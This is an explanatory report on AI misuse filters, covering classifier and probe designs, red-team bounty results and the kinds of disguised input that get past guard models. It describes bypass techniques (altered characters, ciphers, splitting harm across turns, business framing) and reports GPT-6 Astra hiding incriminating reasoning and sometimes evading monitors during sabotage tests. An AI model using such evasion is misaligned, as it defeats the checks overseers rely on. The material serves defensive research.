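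They illustrate this with a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. They assume a fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. With an unfiltered model, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker did as well and got half-detailed answers to the rest, the average chance per step would be 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 would be about 0.0002%.

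That is about 36,000 times lower, although the paper puts the reduction at 100,000 times. The calculation treats every step as independent and equally hard. A real attacker could recover from some failures by asking again, so the filters' actual benefit is probably smaller.

### A constitution and the examples made from it

Anthropic's method begins with a constitution, a list in plain language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the one for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed list also includes phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Anthropic then turns the lists into training data:

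1. A language model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. The team varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The unrestricted model also writes new attacks, working from descriptions of known ones.
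5. The team adds harmless requests from contractors, so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like.

To cover a new threat, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifier. In the team's experiments, larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation generally improved detection. Poor examples could make a classifier worse, so the team recommends checking that each generated attack works on an unprotected model.

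The input and output filters are both small Claude models fine-tuned on this data. The input filter also blocks requests that try to set up a secret code for the answer, because the output filter doesn't receive the request and couldn't decode the answer without it.

The output filter's training has to prepare it to judge unfinished text. Each training answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the training compares the classifier's score after every token with that label. Once the filter stops an answer, the user sees nothing more, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. But if the team trained only on the highest score, only one token in each answer would affect the classifier, which can make training unstable. They therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

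training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A filter like this can stop an answer too late, after the user has already seen harmful information. To test for this, the team ran 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%, and looked at the text a user would have seen before each answer stopped. In 117 cases, that text already contained harmful information, according to a language model that compared it with an unprotected model's answer.

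### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and their best-known results come from both. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and challenged them to get the model to answer ten harmful questions.

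The team estimates from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying to get past the filters, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count. Much of their success came from exploiting the grading. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others prompted very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. The scores therefore probably overstate how much dangerous information the testers obtained.

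The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack in the bounty, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The bounty didn't test whether people would want to use a chatbot with such a strict filter.

The second version was cheaper and much less strict. Anthropic built its classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained them only on chemical weapons and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. This version blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in Anthropic's automated test. It also let fewer attacks through, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less than a larger Claude model simply instructed to act as the classifier.

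This version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. They also depended on how many subjects the filter covered, and when the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

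The filters added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The estimate is based on Anthropic's prices and the average length of real exchanges, about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. Because the inputs were so long, having even a small model read them again was expensive.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a system of this kind to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline.

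In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have patched weaknesses as soon as someone found them. But a determined attacker would have more than a week. The result is still stronger evidence about a usable filter than the bounty result, because the bounty's system, unlike this one, refused nearly half of ordinary requests.

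### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier. The classifier scores the request first, then scores each new batch of tokens as the protected model writes, using the request and the earlier part of the answer as context.

The team didn't need a new training method, because the older system's input classifier worked well when they gave it both sides of the exchange. But the exchange classifier took about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, because the larger input model now had to process the answers too. The old output filter had used a smaller model.

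To reduce computation, the team built a cascade. A small classifier screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a larger one, which made the final decision. The larger classifier never examines what the small one clears, so the team set the small one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their earlier red-teaming examples. They could set it low because a false positive at this stage doesn't block anything.

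The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one. If running the larger one on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade costs:

1/3 × 100% + 1 × 10% = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units

The first stage uses the cheaper model but accounts for 77% of that because it processes everything. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from rebuilding the larger classifier on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and making it run more efficiently, which cut its cost by a factor of three. To save much more, the team needed a cheaper first stage.

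### A probe inside the protected model

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes a token. The model has to compute these anyway to write its answer. The probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and z is the logit. The sigmoid function turns z into a probability, as it does for Perspective. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model. Using fewer layers let more attacks past the probe.

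The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

A simple probe trained on single tokens missed too many attacks, so the team changed its training in two ways. One was to average the logit over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose 15 of them have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, perhaps because it is an alarming word in a harmless sentence. That token alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of the 16 logits is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In live use, the system keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

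The other change was to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each training exchange has one label for the whole text, but harmful answers often begin harmlessly. For example, an answer that ends in instructions for a weapon might open with the same paragraph of school chemistry as a harmless answer. With an ordinary loss, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a score of about 0.5, since half the examples containing it are harmful. The team therefore weighted each token by how harmful the probe already considered it:

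weight of a token = exp(its averaged logit) ÷ sum of exp(averaged logit) over all tokens

In an invented answer with only three averaged logits, −4, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so almost all of the loss comes from the third token. The table compares the weighted loss with a plain average, using the standard penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label.

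| Correct label for the answer | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.06 | 3.03 |

If the probe scores the opening of an answer as harmless and a later part as harmful, it gets almost no penalty when the answer is harmful, because it detected the harm when it appeared. When the answer is harmless, that one high score brings a large penalty. This matches live use, where a single high score is enough to interrupt an answer.

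On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small classifier it would replace and almost as few as the larger one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. All three were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

The probe and the larger classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of the two ordinary classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone. In the final system, the probe escalates an exchange when its score passes a threshold. The larger classifier then scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

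final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A strongly negative logit from the classifier can outweigh a moderately positive one from the probe. For example, if the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final logit is −0.7, which means a 33% probability that the content is harmful.

The probe uses almost no compute itself and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the system uses about 0.055 units of compute, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at about 1% of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4. However, a probe is less portable than an ordinary classifier because it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

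### Four systems under attack

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each design as it was developed, and this time offered between $25,000 and $35,000 for the best results. A jailbreak counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Cost is given relative to that of the older design.

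| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Relative cost | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest failure rate, but there were too few failures to establish that it is the hardest to break. It received 22% of the combined attempts on it and the older design, and had one of their 14 failures. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the final system would have at most one of those failures about 15% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck. The evidence that it is harder to break than the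 two-stage cascade is weaker still. At the cascade's failure rate, testers would have found about 1.7 failures in the final system, and they found one.

The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is better. The three systems that use them had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in favour of exchange classifiers would occur about 4.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since one tester may send thousands of variations on the same idea, so these calculations understate the uncertainty.

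The testing conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made those systems easier to attack. It replaced four of the eight questions and paid less for partial successes. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

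A more serious problem is that the bounty didn't attract the strongest attackers, or at least didn't get their best work. No jailbreak in the programme got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Red-teamers in the programme spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Since the same kind of testing missed the cascade's weaknesses, this doesn't show that the final system has none.

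Anthropic produced all of these failure counts. The testers were from outside the company, but Anthropic set the questions, paid for the work and graded the answers with its own language models.

### Why the older design's refusal rate fell

In the table, the older design has a flag rate of 0.073%, about a fifth of the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they built their own version of the design and measured it under different conditions.

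Different thresholds probably account for much of the gap. The 2026 team set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The 2025 team allowed up to half a percentage point of extra false positives on WildChat's longer conversations and a false-positive rate of up to 5% on its single-question ones. The teams also counted different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals across a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.073% is the share of individual queries that the system refused in its first week of live use. A single refusal in a five-query conversation gives a refusal rate of 100% by conversation but 20% by query. Chance may also have contributed, because the 0.38% depends on so few conversations.

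Anthropic compares the new system's 0.05% with the old 0.38% and reports an 87% drop in refusals. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the final system flags slightly more traffic than the cascade before it. The figures in the table aren't fully comparable either, because the 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filter scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. Anthropic's article calls the 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the rate on all queries, including harmful ones.

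### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, but its first stage looks for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe how, in GPT-5, from 2025, a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and only those went to a second check that used more compute. The first stage of their own system looks for signs of a jailbreak or other misuse. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a harmful purpose, but a topic classifier also escalates many ordinary questions about biology.

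OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the filters around GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in July 2026. The topic classifiers now cover cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. If one flags a message, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI says the August versions of Sol and Luna have the same safeguards.

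Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. OpenAI trains them separately for each model. When a classifier detects a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer on the user's screen while a second check examines it. The answer then resumes or stops. If the second check correctly clears the answer, a false positive in the first stage causes only a short delay.

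These filters deliberately block some dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, such as requests for help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Researchers and security staff who need such help for their work can apply for a programme with looser limits. Everyone else can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users.

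OpenAI tested the whole system on a set of difficult examples from real traffic, its own investigations and artificial conversations. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The table shows recall.

| Subject | Request | Answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure presumably counts an example as caught if the system flagged either the request or the answer. If the misses on requests and answers were independent, overall recall would be about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower because the two checks mostly miss the same cases. The gap is larger for cybersecurity, where checking both the request and the answer raises recall by less than one percentage point over checking the answer alone.

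One possible reason is that the same actions can serve attack and defence. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to fix it or exploit it, and the request and answer could be identical. Biology has dual-use requests too, but OpenAI's policy there is to block a range of laboratory help that the company considers too risky for unvetted users.

An attacker's chance of success can't be read directly from the 80.6% recall, because the test examples are harder than typical harmful traffic, the protected model may refuse on its own, and OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, any of which might trigger a block. If the misses were independent, the filter would let through ten harmful exchanges in a row less than once in ten million attempts. But a disguise that works once will probably work again, which is why OpenAI also concentrates on universal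 jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't report a false positive rate on the same examples, so the figures don't show how much harmless work the filter blocks to reach that recall.

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks with automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on data-centre chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the filters on, it initially solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

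The final figure applies only to the attack that OpenAI had just defended against. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing. It had more information about the filters than an ordinary attacker would.

### Changes for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI strengthened these filters for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its first model at the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. The main change to misuse monitoring is for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Its monitors now use more context for these accounts, and its safeguards are better at handling information from separate conversations. Without this context, an attacker could split a harmful project into conversations that each look legitimate. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from these accounts,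 but that is a change in the model's behaviour rather than in the filters. The 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests also measures the model's behaviour rather than filter recall.

OpenAI added a second kind of monitoring, for harmful actions that the user didn't ask for. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it covers all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and it takes significant computing power. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task if the model appears to be exceeding its authority.

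This monitoring depends partly on the model's reasoning reliably indicating what it will do. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also notes that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

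The new checks can also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that they may flag long-running agents and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but when a developer runs Astra through OpenAI's API, the flagged task stops.

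## What kinds of input get past the filters, and why?

A disguised request gets past a filter when the protected model can interpret something the classifier doesn't recognise. The disguise may break words into unfamiliar pieces, use a language or code missing from the classifier's training data, or put part of the meaning in text the classifier never receives. Other harmful requests are worded like ordinary work, so even a careful human reader might not be able to tell what the user intends.

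### Altered spelling and characters

Guard models process tokens rather than letters. A common word such as "garden" is usually a single token that appears many times in the training data. If the writer adds a space inside the word or replaces a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, the word splits into several rarer tokens. A person can still read it, but the classifier has to recover the word from fragments that seldom appeared together in training.

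Some ways of disguising text reduce a filter's accuracy more than others. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as moderators of Chinese text and found that visually altering the characters lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 percentage points. The models missed more harmful text and wrongly flagged more harmless text.

The effect can be much larger. An early version of the guard from Oblakov and colleagues missed 67.5% of harmful requests under one character disguise, even though its training data included a disguise that differed only in how it replaced a few letters. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the team matched the two versions and rebalanced the training examples. Because the team made several changes at once, the matching may not explain the whole improvement. But the early guard had probably learned one disguise rather than how to read altered text in general.

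Training on disguised text can also make a classifier treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. In a Russian test, the final classifier wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests when they were unaltered and 13.9% after the team altered them. Such a classifier could therefore block more harmless requests from people who type carelessly.

Another countermeasure is to restore the standard characters before the classifier processes the text. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, tests this on 520 prompts. Look-alike characters changed 5.5% of the classifier's decisions about individual labels and reduced its average F1 across categories from 49.6% to 47.7%. Restoring the characters removed the whole effect. However, the developers tested only alterations they could generate themselves, some of which they had used in training. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show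 how well the method works against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Other languages and codes

Classifiers also do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, as WildGuard did in Arabic. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard model, argues that such a guard may be able to process the language well enough, but was never trained to tell harmful from harmless text in it.

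Translated training examples can help classifiers handle other languages. A version of HaloGuard with 0.8 billion parameters scored an F1 of 86.1% on an outside multilingual test. The test and the training data are both translations of English text, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles local slang. *CREST* aims to cover 100 languages by translating its training data into only 13. It groups similar languages and trains on one or two well-resourced languages from each group.

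Coded requests can also get past a classifier because it is often a weaker model than the one it protects. Yang and colleagues note that developers usually keep guard models small so that they respond quickly, which limits what they can detect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic, where they work, has built classifiers from Haiku 4.5, so a protected model could understand a coded request that its filter cannot.

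But a classifier can flag a coded request without decoding it. Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and tried them on Anthropic's current classifier. Most of them almost never got through.

A much simpler program can also detect many codes. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. "The garden is open today" has 24 characters, so if it splits into five tokens, it averages 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length that splits into 16 tokens averages only 1.5. Across about 120,000 ordinary and encoded English prompts, the averages for every kind of encoding were clearly different from those for ordinary text. A low average shows only that the text is unusual, though. Program code and languages that the tokeniser handles poorly would probably have low averages too.

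Yang and colleagues' results show that unusual wording is a poor indicator of harm in general. They tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It averaged an F1 of only 23% to 37% on five sets of requests, depending on the model. The same models averaged 83% to 87% when the researchers asked them whether each request was harmful. Most harmful requests are written in normal prose, so a check for strange text can only supplement a classifier that interprets the meaning.

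Linear probes may narrow the gap between the filter and the model it protects, because they read the model's activations, which may reflect the meaning of a coded request once the model has decoded it. Anthropic argues that these activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

### Harm spread over pieces or turns

A classifier can judge only the text it receives. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), single-prompt guards come from work on direct harm, where one message reveals the purpose. But a user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look legitimate, and spread them over time or among several AI agents. A classifier that checks these requests separately can judge each one correctly and still miss the harmful purpose, which appears only when the requests are read together.

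*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human testers working over several turns got past the defences more than 70% of the time, while single-turn attacks on the same defences succeeded less than 10% of the time. Testing with only single prompts would therefore have made those defences look far stronger than they were.

Giving the classifier the whole conversation is the obvious countermeasure, but a single summary score can still hide the harm. Suppose 19 turns score 0.05 for harm and one scores 0.9. The average is about 0.09, far below a threshold of 0.5. Using the highest score instead would catch that conversation, but it would miss one in which 20 mildly suspicious turns add up to a harmful project.

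*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far the subject has drifted over a conversation, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are weakening. It also measures how soon a detector flags the conversation, since a correct flag does little good once the model has given the last piece of an answer.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an agent carrying out a harmful project may do something harmful in itself, such as obtaining someone's login details, several requests before the one that completes the project. A filter that checks actions could stop the project then, even if every message so far looked innocent.

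### Answers that make sense only beside the request

A user can also ask for an answer in code words or metaphors, and an output filter that doesn't receive the request lacks the information needed to decode them. Anthropic's countermeasure, an exchange classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, roughly halved the rate of serious failures in the company's red-teaming.

There is less evidence about the most dangerous failures. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four jailbreaks that got the older system to answer all eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, but they made about a third as many attempts on it, so the number found per attempt was similar. The main evidence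 that these jailbreaks became harder to find is that one 100-hour search.

### Harmful aims presented as ordinary work

Some harmful requests get past filters without code or odd spelling because the user presents the harmful aim as a business or research task. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on public prompts and 145 new ones. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts that the guards allowed.

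| Kind of prompt | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| New, presented as business tasks | 28 | 87.3% |
| New, presented as research | 47 | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 45.9% |
| JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly direct requests | 100 | 7.8% to 24.4%, by category |

Gaps in training data probably explain part of this, because the data contains more blunt requests than requests that resemble office work. Some of the new prompts are also ambiguous. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. Either a fraudster or a new employee of a real supplier might ask this. Young counts allowing the question as a miss, but many people would allow it too. The new set is also small, and Young wrote the prompts expecting them to be difficult.

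Specialised training can help with unfamiliar vocabulary, as it did for ExpGuard, but it can't resolve cases where a legitimate user and a malicious one could write the same words. Developers then need information from outside the text, which is one reason OpenAI has looser limits for approved researchers and security staff.

Young also found that two guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did so in 13.6% of its responses and a version of IBM's Granite Guardian in 11.1%. Both are based on general language models, so they can revert to answering like chatbots. Users don't normally see a guard's output, so the main danger is that a filter that blocks only on the word "unsafe" would let the request through, while one that requires an explicit "safe" would block it.

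### What an answer is worth after a bypass

An attacker needs to get past the filter and also receive an answer that is correct and detailed enough to use. Disguises can make such an answer harder to get, because the protected model may have to reassemble the question, solve it and then write the answer in an unusual form, and it can make errors at each step.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The questions are harmless, so the researchers could compare answers with and without a disguise. They tested Claude Opus 4 with two disguises that split up the request and obscured the answer.

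| | Accuracy | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | – |
| First disguise | 32.3% | 56% |
| Second disguise | 49% | 34% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The model kept only about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first disguise, and about half under the second. Someone who relied on these answers for a complex scientific project would make many mistakes, and a person without training might not notice them.

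The result supports the claim that bypassing a filter often makes the answer worse, but not that it always does. The test covered only two disguises and one model, and one disguise reduced the model's ability much less than the other. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers could probably find disguises that preserve more of that ability.

Other researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures it by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then checking the answers they give when jailbroken. According to Zhu and colleagues, the loss in those tests ranged from almost nothing to over 90%, depending on the attack.

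Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. They tried their 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning effort. Much of the difference is because more capable models are better at decoding ciphers. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts.

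These averages may understate the loss on longer projects, where one mistake can lead to others. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. But splitting up the work can avoid the loss. In a test on 12 cybersecurity tasks in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a model solved 63.9% of the tasks when another model divided them up and 44.4% when asked directly.

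### How success rates mislead

Zhu and colleagues measured both how often the jailbreaks got past the filter and how much accuracy the models' answers lost, because a jailbreak can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For the first measure, they tried the jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models and counted how often Anthropic's classifier did not trigger.

| Jailbreak | Got past the classifier | Accuracy lost |
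|---|---|---|
| An automated attack | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| The best of the others with a small loss | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the rest | Close to 0% | Varied widely |

A ranking based only on the first column would put some ciphers close to the automated attack despite their much worse answers, and one based only on accuracy would include many jailbreaks that the classifier almost always stops. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release. Their accuracy tests used harmless questions and only Claude models, so the loss on real weapons questions could differ.

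A similar approach works for harmful posts, which succeed only if other people can still understand them. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's security researchers, multiplies the share of rewritten posts that get past a moderation model by how much of the original meaning they keep, so an unreadable rewrite scores zero. If 60% of the rewrites get through but keep only half their meaning, the score is 30%. Lower scores are better. GPT-5.4 scored 22.3%, and the developers' own larger model scored 20.6%. This score is fairer than the bypass rate, but it doesn't show whether a model misses a few clear messages or many garbled ones.

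Evaluators also have to decide which answers are useful. Anthropic has a language model write a list of criteria for each question, counts how many the answer meets, and compares this number with the score of an unprotected model's answer. Other evaluators ask a language model for an overall verdict, and their standards may differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six evaluators, counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes. A stricter test could give a lower success rate for the same answers.

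The judge's mistakes also affect the result:

reported success = true success × share of successes recognised + (1 − true success) × share of failures counted as successes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that two attacks can swap places in a ranking if the judge makes different mistakes on the answers they elicit. The table gives a made-up example.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
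| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Successes that the judge recognises | 70% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 5% | 20% |
| Reported success rate | 31% | 41% |

Using the same judge for both attacks doesn't solve this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can differ between attacks and between protected models. Some common judges, for example, count answers with invented details as successes.

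Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes and its errors are independent, there is about an 87% chance that it will count at least one success in 100 failed attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the highest-ranked attack kept generating samples until the judge counted one as a success. When the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives, that attack had the lowest success rate. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each harmful request instead of stopping at the first.

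### Why old attacks overstate robustness

Developers train their classifiers on published attacks, so testing with a fixed set of those attacks partly measures what the classifiers have already learned. In Young's tests, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in its training data, but acknowledges that the new prompts may be harder or different in style.

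Young's comparison exaggerates the drop for some other guards. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything would score much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but its published error rates imply that it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

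A guard that scores well on plain requests can score much lower on disguised ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports results for four unnamed guards on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak-style prompts. One guard's F1 fell from 97.6% on HarmBench to 66.1% on WildJailbreak. Two others scored above 96% on WildJailbreak, though those guards may have been trained on similar prompts.

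*Yuvion LLM* makes the comparison within single categories of harm. The developers tested their larger model on a fixed set of posts and on new rewrites that an automated program generated to try to get past it. A better model has a higher F1 and a lower combined bypass score.

| Category | F1 on the fixed set | Combined bypass score on new rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling and fraud | 95.7% | 33.7% |
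| Abuse | 95.3% | 16.7% |
| Advertising | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Pornography | 92.3% | 16.8% |
| Spam | 57.2% | 29.1% |

The model did best on gambling and fraud in the fixed set but worst on that category in the new rewrites, so a company that used only the fixed set would have had no reason to worry about it.

Averaging a classifier's results over many old attacks can hide a serious weakness, because an attacker can ignore the attacks that fail and use the one that works. Most of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks almost never got past Anthropic's classifier, so an average over all of them would make the classifier look strong.

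## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released behind strict filters?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters on the subjects where it thought the model could do serious damage. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, so the public release of Fable 5 depended on the filters.

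Anthropic built classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic set the biology filter to catch most requests on the subject because it was no longer certain that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That ability is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

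Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours on the filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside group, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable complied with none of the group's harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 jailbreak techniques. This is weaker evidence than the bounty because those techniques were already public.

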